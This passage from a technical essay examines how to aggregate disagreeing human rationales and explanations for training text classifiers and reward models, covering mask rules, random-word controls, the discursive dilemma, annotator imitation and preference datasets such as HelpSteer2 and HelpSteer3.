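Kamp and colleagues conclude that including disputed words helps, since the ratio of F1 with rationales to F1 without them is mostly higher for union than for intersection. But training without rationales uses no mask, so the F1 without them should be the same in both comparisons. For ModernBERT it was 0.499 in one and 0.547 in the other, presumably because of variation between training runs. Dividing both supervised results by the average of these baselines (0.523) gives a ratio of 1.16 for union and 1.19 for intersection, which reverses the ranking. The ranking also reverses for Pythia. In absolute terms, intersection did better for two models and the rules were practically tied for the other two.

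Their other evidence for union has a similar weakness. They trained separate models to find the words in each kind of mask and compared them with a baseline that gives every word the more common label. BERT beat this baseline by 15% on union masks but only 4% on intersection masks. However, intersection masks contain so few words that the baseline already scored 0.863, so the largest possible gain was 16%, compared with 54% for union masks. BERT achieved about a quarter of the possible gain in both cases.

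### Random words as a control

Any extra loss can change how a model trains, whatever words are in the mask. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested this by training some models on human rationales and others on the same number of randomly chosen words, taken from outside the human rationale where possible. They tried five attention losses on BERT and on DeBERTa, a later relative, with three seeds each. These are BERT's F1 scores on film reviews, averaged over the five losses:

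| Training reviews | No supervision | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

With 200 or 500 reviews, random words produced almost 90% of the gain. With the full training set, neither kind of mask made much difference. In Muscato and colleagues' experiment on hate speech, random tokens also produced most of the improvement from union masks.

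Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the attention loss acts as noise that keeps the model from memorising its training data. To check, they shuffled the labels, so that a model could fit them only by memorising. Without the attention loss, BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With it, neither model did, and human and random masks gave similar results.

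If words that nobody chose work nearly as well as words that people chose, the few words that differ between a union mask and a majority mask are unlikely to affect accuracy much. This seems especially true of *HateXplain*, the source of most comparisons between rules. It was the only one of the four datasets in this study on which supervision didn't improve performance on data from other sources.

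Human rationales did help more when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and edited some of them so that sentences ended in exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. When they edited 75% of the reviews, BERT trained without attention supervision had an F1 of only 0.55 on unmodified reviews. With a squared-error attention loss, F1 was 0.83 for human rationales and 0.57 for random words. The random words never included the altered punctuation, so human rationales didn't help just by drawing attention away from it. But BERT still got almost every review wrong when the punctuation pointed to the opposite label, so the rationales reduced its reliance on the shortcut but didn't eliminate it.

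The choice of rule is therefore most likely to matter when the data contains a shortcut and annotators disagree about whether to mark it. For example, if exclamation marks are the shortcut and one annotator in three highlights whole sentences, punctuation included, a union mask trains the model towards the shortcut but a majority mask doesn't.

### How the reference mask decides the ranking

With several annotators, the reference mask behind a plausibility score is itself the product of an aggregation rule. In Tsukamoto and Li's example, the annotators marked tokens {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 6}, so the intersection mask is {3}, the majority mask is {1, 3} and the union mask is {1, 2, 3, 6}. Suppose three models have each learned one of these masks perfectly. Their token F1 scores are:

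| Tokens the model marks | Against intersection | Against majority | Against union | Average over the three annotators | Worst-matched annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3} | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| {1, 3} | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| {1, 2, 3, 6} | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Each model gets a perfect score when the developer makes the reference with the same rule used in training. That score is evidence that the model learned its target, but not that the target was good. A study that trains and tests on union masks will tend to find that union gives the most plausible explanations.

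Scoring a model against each annotator separately avoids a merged reference, but the developer then has to combine the scores. In this example, the model that marks {1, 3} scores better on average, while the one that marks all four tokens scores better with its worst-matched annotator. The choice between them depends on whether the developer wants to please most people or leave nobody out. Reporting every annotator's score lets readers see this difference, and would also reveal gaps between demographic groups, such as those Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues measured.

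Agreement among annotators is a useful benchmark for a model but not an upper limit. The three annotators match one another with an average F1 of 0.57, while two of the models score about 0.73 or higher. A compromise is often closer to each annotator than the annotators are to each other, even if none of them would give it as a reason.

### Matching human reasons without relying on them

A model can also learn to produce the right explanation while basing its predictions on something else. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a transformer on film reviews, supervised its attention in the last layer, and then examined it with other explanation methods. Attention rollout combines the attention from all layers, input × gradient is a form of saliency, and DecompX tracks each word's contribution through the whole network. The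 scores are the percentage chance that a method ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so 50 is chance level:

| | No rationales | Last-layer attention supervised | Rollout forced to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| F1 on reviews from the same source | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
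| F1 on longer film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |

Supervision more than doubled the score for last-layer attention but barely changed the scores for the other methods in the table. This can happen because a transformer mixes information between words in its earlier layers. In the restaurant review, the model could copy information about "evening" into its representation of "cold" and then attend to "cold" in the last layer. The attention would match the human mask even though the prediction depended on "evening".

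In the last column, Ferreira and colleagues required rollout to match the rationales almost as closely as it could. Every method then showed more reliance on the marked words, but classification got worse on both kinds of review. This requirement is extreme, so a more moderate one might not harm classification as much. The rationales also came from an algorithm that used people's sentiment ratings of phrases, not from people who were asked for their reasons. Even so, the result is evidence against the usual explanation for gains on new data, that supervised models rely more on the words people consider important.

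Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, add a loss that trains the classifier to give the correct label a higher score when it reads only the human rationale than when it reads random words from the same text. This loss doesn't supervise an explanation, and the model can't reduce it by merely making its attention look right. They report much more plausible explanations with only a small drop in accuracy.

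Faithfulness tests can detect such a mismatch, but not reliably. If deleting a highlighted word sharply lowers the model's confidence, the prediction probably depended on that word, but the model may have used the word even if its confidence falls only slightly. For example, a model that uses both "cold" and "ignored" may lose little confidence when one is deleted, because either word can support the prediction.

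Deletion also produces strange texts, and the strangeness itself may affect the model's output. On MultiRC, Carton and colleagues found that deleting everything outside the human rationale raised BERT's accuracy by almost 6 points, while replacing the same words with a mask token lowered it. The difference disappeared after they trained the model on shortened texts as well as full ones.

Sufficiency has two further problems for comparing rules. It tends to favour longer masks, because the more words a mask keeps, the closer the shortened text is to the original. As this would predict, Kamp and colleagues found better sufficiency for union than for intersection in all four models. They also calculate sufficiency from the probability of the correct label, so the score depends on the model's accuracy as well as the rationale's quality. That probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it started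 above 0.5, which means the model's original prediction was correct. This explains their surprising finding that texts with the worst sufficiency tended to have the most accurate predictions.

A perfect faithfulness score wouldn't show that a model's reasons were good, because a model that relied entirely on exclamation marks and highlighted them would also get a perfect score. Other explanation methods can also miss real changes. In the planted-shortcut experiment, human rationales improved BERT's predictions, but SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by removing words in different combinations, showed no corresponding change.

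### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test would train the same model with every rule, keep the class labels fixed, and score each version against the intersection, majority and union masks as well as against each annotator. It would also need controls to separate the effect of the rule from the effects of having an extra loss and a longer mask:

| Training mask | What the comparison with it tests |
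|---|---|
| None | Whether supervision helps at all |
| Random words, as many as in each rule's mask | Whether it matters which words people chose |
| Majority mask plus random words, up to the size of the union mask | Whether the disputed words help, or just the longer mask |

More training runs let the test detect smaller differences. If accuracy varies as much as in Eilertsen and colleagues' runs on *HateXplain* (a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points), detecting a one-point difference 80% of the time takes about eight runs per rule, and half a point takes about 31. With three runs per rule, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 points or more. These figures ignore the uncertainty from the choice of test posts.

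Each rule also needs its own search for training settings. For one loss on the film reviews, the best λ that Herrewijnen and colleagues found ranged from 0.13 to 25.5, depending on the number of training reviews. On a dataset of shorter reviews, with 100 training examples, they selected a learning rate for the unsupervised BERT model at least 200 times lower than for any supervised model, which may explain part of the unsupervised model's poor result. Even well-tuned models are hard to compare at a single λ, because one rule may influence the explanation more strongly than another. Resck and colleagues train models across a range of loss weights and keep those that no other model beats on both accuracy and plausibility. Plotting the accuracy and plausibility of these models for each rule would show whether one rule gives more plausible explanations at the same accuracy.

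Developers should include data from new sources in the test, because a model that relies on a shortcut can still score well on familiar data. Ferreira and colleagues found that neither accuracy nor plausibility on familiar data predicted accuracy on new data. Testing on new data also takes more runs, because scores can vary more between seeds. Across their 15 seeds, F1 for the model without rationales had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on familiar reviews and 4.4 on the longer film reviews, so the 2.1-point gain from attention supervision on the longer reviews could be chance.

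Researchers could test the rules against a known answer by planting a shortcut. They could add misleading punctuation to the training reviews, include it in the masks of one of three simulated annotators, and compare how each rule's model handles reviews with the punctuation reversed. In a second version, only one annotator would mark the words that still predict the label on new data. Union should do badly in the first version and well in the second, and majority voting should do the opposite. The size of the two effects would show how much a developer loses by choosing the wrong rule.

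## Combining explanations written in words

The rules for masks all need annotators to mark the same list of tokens, so that a developer can count the marks on each one. Written explanations have no such list. Suppose three people explain why the restaurant review is negative:

- The soup was cold.
- The waiter was rude.
- The staff ignored them.

A majority vote on each word position keeps "The" in first place and "was" in third, and nothing else.

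Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, explain why the usual averages don't work for text. People can write endlessly many different sentences, so there is rarely a most common one. Sentences have no mean unless someone summarises them, and sorting them alphabetically to find a median would be pointless. A developer can instead choose one person's explanation, sort the explanations into categories and count how many fall into each, have a language model write a synthesis, or keep each person's explanation.

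### Choosing the explanation closest to the others

The simplest method that Braylan and colleagues propose needs only a measure of the distance d between two texts. Each explanation u gets a score:

score(u) = average of d(u, v) over all the other explanations v of the same item

The rule picks the explanation with the lowest score. If d is 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones, the rule picks the most common answer, so it extends voting to answers that are only partly alike.

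Their example has three English translations of an Urdu sentence about Hamas and Israel. The first two are fluent and differ mainly in whether the two sides should "make peace" or "reconcile". The third is garbled. The distances come from GLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share:

| | Distance to 1 | Distance to 2 | Distance to 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation 1 | – | 0.433 | 0.859 | 0.646 |
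| Translation 2 | 0.433 | – | 0.876 | 0.655 |
| Translation 3 | 0.859 | 0.876 | – | 0.867 |

The rule picks the first translation by a narrow margin and clearly rejects the third.

Braylan and colleagues tested this on three sets of Japanese sentences, each with about ten English translations by crowdworkers. They scored the chosen translations against an existing one:

| GLEU score | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
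|---|---|---|---|
| A random worker's translation | 0.189 | 0.178 | 0.166 |
| Smallest average distance | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| Distances weighted by estimated reliability | 0.246 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Best translation available | 0.493 | 0.367 | 0.355 |

Choosing the most central translation achieved between a quarter and a third of the possible improvement over a random choice. Weighting workers by reliability improved results slightly on two sets but worsened them on the largest. In simulations of other tasks, weighting often gave little or no benefit with fewer than five annotators per item, and few datasets have five or more explanations per item.

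This method suits translations better than explanations, because translators of the same text are all trying to express the same meaning, while people explaining a label may have different reasons for it. Braylan and colleagues themselves advise against aggregation when a task is subjective or has many equally valid answers.

The most central explanation, meaning the one with the smallest average distance from the others, can be the least informative. Suppose two people mention the cold soup, two mention the rude waiter and one writes "They had a bad evening". Explanations of the same complaint are 0.2 apart, explanations of different complaints are 0.9 apart, and the vague one is 0.6 from all the others. Each specific explanation has an average distance of (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6) ÷ 4, or 0.65. The vague one has an average distance of 0.6, so it is the most central even though it gives no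 reason.

The result also depends on the measure of distance. A measure based on shared word sequences would place "The soup was cold" closer to "The soup was not cold" than to "Their food needed reheating", which is closer in meaning. A measure that compares meanings should do better, and a rival method that used a language model to measure distance scored 0.282 on the third set of translations. With any measure, the chosen explanation is one that a person wrote, so its parts fit together. But the rule discards the other explanations and any record of how many people shared the chosen reason.

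### Coding reasons and counting them

To find out how common each reason is, a developer can code the explanations into categories, such as "food" and "service", or use an existing taxonomy like the one in *LiTEx*. The codes are labels, so majority voting and the Dawid-Skene model work on them without changes.

Coding loses whatever the categories don't distinguish. If two moderators defend a post because of its context, one may mean that the writer was joking with a friend and the other that the writer was quoting an insult to condemn it. Both explanations get the code "context", but a model would need different evidence to recognise the two situations. Coding also reduces the explanations to a tally, which can serve as an extra label in training but can't teach a model to write an explanation.

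A finer scheme could record each explanation as a set of yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a request is harmful and whether it has a legitimate use. This keeps more of the argument, but counting votes on each judgment can produce results that contradict each other.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a language model should refuse a request if, and only if, the request is both harmful and without legitimate use. Three reviewers judge one request:

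| | Harmful? | No legitimate use? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's judgments are consistent, but the majority's are not, because two of the three accept each premise and two oppose refusal. A developer who trains on the majority's verdict and the majority's reasons would teach the model to answer the request while explaining that it is harmful and has no legitimate use. Pairing a majority label with a majority mask, as in Muscato and colleagues' hard targets, carries the same risk, but the contradiction is seldom visible in highlighted words.

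List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts where several judges decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. List and Pettit show that it can be more extreme with three premises. In their example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so every premise has a two-to-one majority, but all three oppose the sacrifice.

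They also proved that changing the voting threshold doesn't solve the problem. Their theorem concerns two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions P and Q, the conjunction "P and Q", and its negation. It assumes that each person's judgments are complete (they accept each proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). No aggregation rule can guarantee collective judgments with these same properties while meeting three conditions:

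- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** the result doesn't depend on which person holds which views.
- **Systematicity:** the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on people's judgments of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The case of the three reviewers shows why. Let P be "the request is harmful" and Q be "it has no legitimate use". Two reviewers accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Under anonymity and systematicity, propositions with equal support get the same result, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because that means accepting "not P", "not Q" and "both P and Q".

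The result holds for many other rules and sets of propositions. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains that "P or Q" or "if P then Q" can replace the conjunction. If only anonymity is dropped, the only rules that remain are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one fixed person's judgments.

A developer therefore has to give something up. Discussion might bring the reviewers' views close enough together for majority voting to work, but the rule would still fail for other combinations of views, so this gives up universal domain. Requiring more than two thirds of the votes would prevent contradictions here, but all three reviewers would then have to agree, and the group would reach no judgment on harm, legitimate use or refusal.

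List thinks the most promising approach is to let the judgment on one proposition depend on people's views about the others. One such rule picks the consistent set of judgments that differs least in total from the reviewers' own sets. This resembles choosing the most central explanation, but the chosen set need not be any reviewer's own. For this request, each reviewer's set differs from each of the other two by two judgments, for a total of four. A set that rejects both premises and refusal would differ from the reviewers' sets by a total of five. The three reviewers' sets therefore tie, and the developer needs a further rule to choose between them.

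### Deciding by premises or by conclusions

A simpler way to avoid the contradiction is to count only some of the votes. Deciding by premises means voting on harm and legitimate use, then working out the verdict from the results. The model would then refuse the request, even though two reviewers oppose refusal. Deciding by conclusions means voting only on refusal. The model would then answer the request, but the group would have no agreed reason to put in the training target, because reviewers 2 and 3 oppose refusal for incompatible reasons.

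Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, used Condorcet's jury theorem to compare deciding by premises with deciding by conclusions. They found that deciding by premises is always better for reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. If only the verdict matters, deciding by premises is still usually better, but deciding by conclusions is sometimes more reliable.

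A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of judging each premise correctly, independently of the other premise and the other reviewers. The chances of a correct verdict are:

| The truth about the request | Deciding by premises | Deciding by conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and without legitimate use | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | 83% | 89% |
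| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Deciding by premises catches more of the requests that the model should refuse, but it also wrongly refuses more of the others. If those others all meet exactly one of the two conditions, deciding by premises gives more correct verdicts overall only when the model should refuse at least 30% of requests.

The comparison changes if the reasons have to be right too. Majority votes on the two premises are both correct 61% of the time, whatever the truth about the request. The chance that most reviewers each judge both premises correctly is only 49%. Adding reviewers widens this gap. Each reviewer has only a 49% chance of getting both premises right, so as the group grows, a vote on the conclusion becomes almost certain to reject a justified refusal, while the votes on the premises become almost certain to be correct. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalised Bovens and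 Rabinowicz's model and also favour deciding by premises when a group wants to judge both the facts and the reasons correctly.

Like the jury theorem, these results assume that each premise has a true answer, which is doubtful for a question such as whether a joke is harmful. Deciding by premises also gives reviewers a reason to misreport their views, as List points out for judges in court. Reviewer 2 could prevent the refusal by claiming the request is harmless. In a training set, this would also leave a false rationale for the model to learn from.

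### How a synthesis can invent a consensus

A language model can read all the explanations and write a new one that combines them, which is the closest thing to averaging text. This works well when the reasons are compatible and each is sufficient alone. For example, "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored them" fairly explains why people found a restaurant review negative, even if nobody mentioned both complaints.

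The three reviewers' explanations are riskier to combine. A model asked to summarise them could write that the reviewers found the request harmful and saw no legitimate use for it. A majority holds each of these views, but only reviewer 1 holds both. If the model adds "so the assistant should refuse", it attributes to the group a decision that most of its members oppose. Readers would see more agreement in this summary than in the table of votes, which at least shows the contradiction.

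A synthesis can also be so vague that everyone agrees with it. All three reviewers might accept that "the request raises questions about harm and legitimate use", but a model can't learn from this whether to refuse. Even an accurate summary leaves out how many people gave each reason and which reasons came from the same person, unless the developer asks for both. It may also join two people's observations with "because", creating an argument that neither of them made.

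The developer can prevent some of this by having the model list the annotators who support each claim, and by rejecting any synthesis that no single annotator supports in full. Annotators could also check whether the synthesis gives their own reason, and not only whether it makes sense, because people often accept arguments they wouldn't have made. In VariErr, some annotators even accepted an explanation that its writer later rejected.

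### Keeping one explanation per person

The simplest way to avoid merging explanations is to train on each one separately. If the explanations are masks, the loss still merges them, because the model has only one score per token. But a language model predicts each word from the words before it, so it can learn that "cold" follows "The soup was" and "rude" follows "The waiter was". With enough data, it could produce each explanation about as often as people gave it, without mixing them.

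The aggregation rule then depends on how the developer generates text. Suppose two people write "The soup was cold", and three others write "The waiter was rude", "The waiter ignored them" and "The waiter forgot the order". Random sampling produces the soup complaint 40% of the time. Always choosing the most likely next word never produces it, even though it is the most common whole sentence, because three of the five explanations continue with "waiter" after "The".

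Two studies from 2026 trained models to write explanations as a particular annotator would. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi and colleagues compared two ways of giving Flan-T5, a small text generator, information about each VariErr annotator. One puts the annotator's demographic details, a special token for that person and the labels into the prompt. The other converts the internal representation of the team's annotator-aware classifier into vectors and places them before the text in the generator's input.

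The second method matched the annotators' own explanations slightly better in meaning (an average similarity of 0.53, compared with 0.51 for the first) and slightly worse in wording. The first method's design was flawed because its prompts contained the annotator's real labels in training but the classifier's probabilities in testing. One explanation it generated ends by reporting those probabilities, which no annotator would do.

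The demographic details can't show much here because each of the four annotators has a different combination of age, gender, nationality and education, which identifies that person just as a name would. Three are Chinese master's students in their twenties, and the fourth is a 33-year-old German postdoc. The model matched the postdoc's explanations best, but with only one such annotator, nobody can tell whether age, education, nationality or individual style was responsible.

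Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, first checked whether the annotators had habits to learn. The annotators did have consistent habits, but these were only faintly detectable in a single explanation. The researchers used VariErr and a second dataset, in which four annotators scored from −5 to 5 how far two questions were paraphrases of each other and explained their scores. They turned each VariErr label and explanation into a list of numbers and removed the part that reflected the item itself. A classifier could then identify the writer of a single explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time.

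Chen and colleagues trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights for a language model, on each person's 250 to 300 annotations. They then trained each adapter to prefer that person's explanation to another annotator's explanation of the same item. For VariErr, both explanations had to support the same label, so that the model would learn from the explanation and not the verdict. The loss for each pair is

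−log σ(β[(log P(own) − log P₀(own)) − (log P(other) − log P₀(other))])

P is the probability that the model gives to an annotation, P₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (here 0.1) controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the person's own explanation becomes more likely relative to the other one, which need not be wrong.

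To test the result, they showed another language model the generated answer and the four annotators' real answers, and asked which real answer the generated one most resembled. The table shows how often the model picked the right annotator. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| | Inference, Qwen3 | Inference, Llama 3.2 | Paraphrase, Qwen3 | Paraphrase, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
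| No information about the annotator | 23.7% | 26.5% | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| A profile and 50 examples in the prompt | 28.2% | 27.5% | 51.0% | 37.0% |
| Adapter for each annotator | 30.0% | 28.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Adapter with preference training | 32.8% | 29.7% | 56.0% | 53.0% |

On the inference task, the best model scored only about eight percentage points above chance. Imitation worked much better on the paraphrase task, but the judge also saw the scores, and some of the success may come from differences in how people use the scale. Preference training did better in every column, by 1.5 to 4.8 points, but each figure has a standard error of 2 to 2.5 points, so the individual gains are uncertain.

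The models imitated annotators more convincingly when a classifier judged their explanations in groups. It gave the intended VariErr annotator an average probability of 0.87 for groups of 20 explanations from the Qwen3 model with preference training, compared with 0.49 for the prompted model. This test somewhat favours preference training, because Chen and colleagues used a similar classifier to choose which version of each adapter to keep. They also acknowledge that the classifier responds to writing habits as well as reasoning.

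In one example from Chen and colleagues, the premise is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane", and the hypothesis is that the speaker truly thinks the prior situation shows this. The annotator's explanation was that the text doesn't specify what shows that history repeats itself. The explanation from the model with preference training was that the text doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks. Chen and colleagues count this as an improvement because both explanations point out missing information. But the missing information is different in each, so the model reproduced the annotator's usual kind of objection without the annotator's reason.

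Both studies used VariErr, so together they cover at most eight people. Chen and colleagues also found that a single shared model, given the identity of the annotator to imitate, distinguished the annotators much less well than separate adapters. This casts some doubt on Sarumi and colleagues' shared design, but training separate adapters would take a lot of computing for a dataset with hundreds of annotators. The base models had only three or four billion parameters, and much larger models did better with prompting alone, though not on every measure of imitation.

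Keeping everyone's explanations preserves the most information, but also their mistakes. An adapter that learns how someone writes will also learn that person's habitual mistakes. The developer still has to decide whose explanation the final system should give.

### Rewriting the instructions

All of these methods keep the question fixed. Another approach is to treat disagreement as a sign that the question was unclear and use people's reasons to rewrite the instructions. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, using a codebook for labelling what tutors do in mathematics lessons. The codebook had 29 labels, plus "none". Like a grading rubric, it defined each label and gave examples of what does and doesn't count.

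Six language models from different companies first applied an early version of the codebook to 6,595 things that tutors had said. He and colleagues measured the models' disagreement about each one as

D = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ 6

where p is the share of models that chose each label. D is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels, and 1 if all six choose different labels. Two education experts then labelled 120 of the disputed cases, 60 each, and wrote a rationale for every label. Another language model used the labels and rationales to rewrite 24 of the codebook's entries.

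For comparison, the experts also edited revisions that the model had proposed, and answered its questions about unclear rules. To test each codebook, the six models used it to label 4,032 new cases, and He and colleagues compared their combined labels with the experts' agreed ones:

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by the model without the experts | 53.1% |
| The model's rewrite, with the experts editing 12 entries | 53.7% |
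| Rewritten from the experts' answers (best of four versions) | 60.5% |
| Rewritten from the experts' labels and rationales | 64.9% |
| The experts' own revision after six months | 57.8% |

The model's rewrite alone didn't help, so the improvement probably came from the experts' input. Each expert took less than three hours to write their labels and rationales. He and colleagues conclude that this approach can shorten months of revision to days.

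That conclusion overstates the benefit of the short method. The same two experts had spent months labelling lessons, including the test cases, and could use what they had learned in their rationales. They also wrote the rationales after completing the other two exercises, which gave them more practice. The experts' own codebook may also have been easier for people to follow than for the language models that applied it in the test.

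The study also doesn't test what happens when people's reasons conflict. The models' disagreements determined which cases the experts saw. Only one expert explained each case, so the model that rewrote the codebook never had to reconcile two rationales for the same case. Earlier crowdsourcing systems such as Revolt did use disagreement between people to find unclear definitions.

Clearer instructions suit disagreements like the one about George Stephanopoulos's following, where annotators were answering different questions. Clearer instructions could also help the three reviewers. If reviewer 3 considers the request harmless because the information is already in libraries, a new rule could settle whether public information can count as harmful. Reviewers who followed the rule would agree about harm, though not necessarily about the values behind the rule.

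## Disagreeing reasons in feedback for language models

Language model developers collect human reasons in several forms. Annotators who choose between two answers may write a justification for their choice. Others label the steps of a worked solution as right or wrong, or write a critique of a single answer. Experts write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. Many of these reasons reach the language model through a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score outputs. Developers then use those scores to train the language model.

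### What a reward model learns from a choice

Suppose an annotator reads a prompt x and prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the annotator prefers y⁺. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

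When several annotators judge the same pair, this loss averages their choices, as cross-entropy does with masks. If a share s of them prefers one answer and the developer trains on every choice, the loss for that pair is lowest when σ(difference) = s. For a two-to-one split, that difference is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the developer instead trains only on the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the reward model learns to treat a disputed pair like a unanimous one.

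Neither version records why anyone chose an answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Annotators might prefer different replies because they rank accuracy, referral to a doctor and reassurance differently. The data would show that these annotators disagreed, but it would not show different priorities among annotators who chose the same reply.

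### Scoring an accurate but curt answer

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer is accurate and friendly, and the other is wrong and curt. Two annotators prefer the first answer, one because it is accurate and the other because it is friendly. The reward model then has to score a new answer that is accurate but curt.

A simple reward model might add one weight for accuracy and another for friendliness. The two choices constrain only the sum of the weights. If training stops when the sum reaches 4, the preferred answer gets a probability of 98%. Gradient descent splits the sum evenly if both weights start at zero and the model represents both qualities equally strongly. If the model instead represents friendliness twice as strongly, friendliness contributes four times as much to the score as accuracy, because its weight grows twice as fast and each unit of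 that weight counts twice as much.

A developer can use the reasons to train the model to judge whether an answer satisfies them. In the table, an answer scores 4 points if it fully satisfies the stated reasons and 0 if it doesn't satisfy them at all.

| Training | Accurate, friendly | Accurate, curt | Wrong, friendly | Wrong, curt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice alone, equal signals | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
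| Choice alone, friendliness twice as strong | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| One merged reason, "accurate and friendly" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A checklist with both reasons | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate reasons, annotator 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate reasons, annotator 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If the reward model is trained on the choice alone, its score for the new answer depends on how it happened to represent accuracy and friendliness before training. Training on a merged reason is worse for this answer. A language model summarising the two explanations could easily write "accurate and friendly". A reward model that treated this as a single requirement would score the accurate but curt answer no higher than the wrong and curt one, although neither annotator asked for both qualities.

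Keeping the reasons separate preserves the most information. The scores for the new answer still average 2, the same as the checklist's score, but the developer can see that the answer would satisfy one annotator and disappoint the other. For a question about food safety, the developer could then give accuracy more weight.

The separate scores are valid only if annotators care about nothing they left out of their reasons. The first annotator may also dislike curt answers, and may have mentioned only accuracy because it mattered more. The developer could find out by asking both annotators to compare an accurate, curt answer with a wrong, friendly one. That comparison would also help estimate the relative size of the choice-only model's weights, so a written reason is partly a substitute for comparisons that nobody has collected.

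### Justifications attached to preferences

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people judge most pairs of answers. Each person gave a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and wrote a justification. The researchers averaged the three most similar scores for each pair and rounded the result. They discarded the 10% of pairs for which even those three scores were more than two points apart. They also excluded from training the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to 0, leaving 7,118 pairs.

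This rule is stricter than majority voting. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, so a two-to-one split between mild preferences counts as no preference. The filters raised agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, from 0.49 to 0.88, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take as a sign of reliable data. But picking the most similar scores and dropping the pairs that still differ would raise agreement even if people had scored at random.

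None of these filters uses the annotators' reasons. The two annotators in the rice example would pass them all because they made the same choice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues made two sets of justifications, after leaving out the 7.6% that never stated which answer was better. The larger set has 24,698 justifications, up to three per pair. The smaller has one per pair, chosen at random from those written by annotators whose score matched the overall score. In the smaller set, chance would determine whether the model learned about accuracy or tone from the rice example.

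The instructions had already influenced which reasons people gave. They told annotators to judge answers by how well they followed the prompt, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Tone wasn't on the list. A language model classified 61% of the justifications as citing correctness and only 6% as citing stylistic qualities, such as friendliness or humour. Those figures may reflect the guidelines more than what the annotators value.

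*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor, uses almost the same procedure. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged 40,476 pairs, again with three to five people per pair, and explained each choice in one or two sentences. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most and excluded pairs with large disagreements, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. The written reasons could have helped to tell these two problems apart.

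The strength of people's preferences also seems to depend on who recruited them. Annotators from one vendor mostly gave clear preferences, while those from a second vendor, who judged the multilingual pairs, more often gave slight ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the vendors trained people differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A method that treats strong preferences as confident ones would therefore tend to rate the first vendor's annotators as more confident.

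### Critiques reduced to shared criteria

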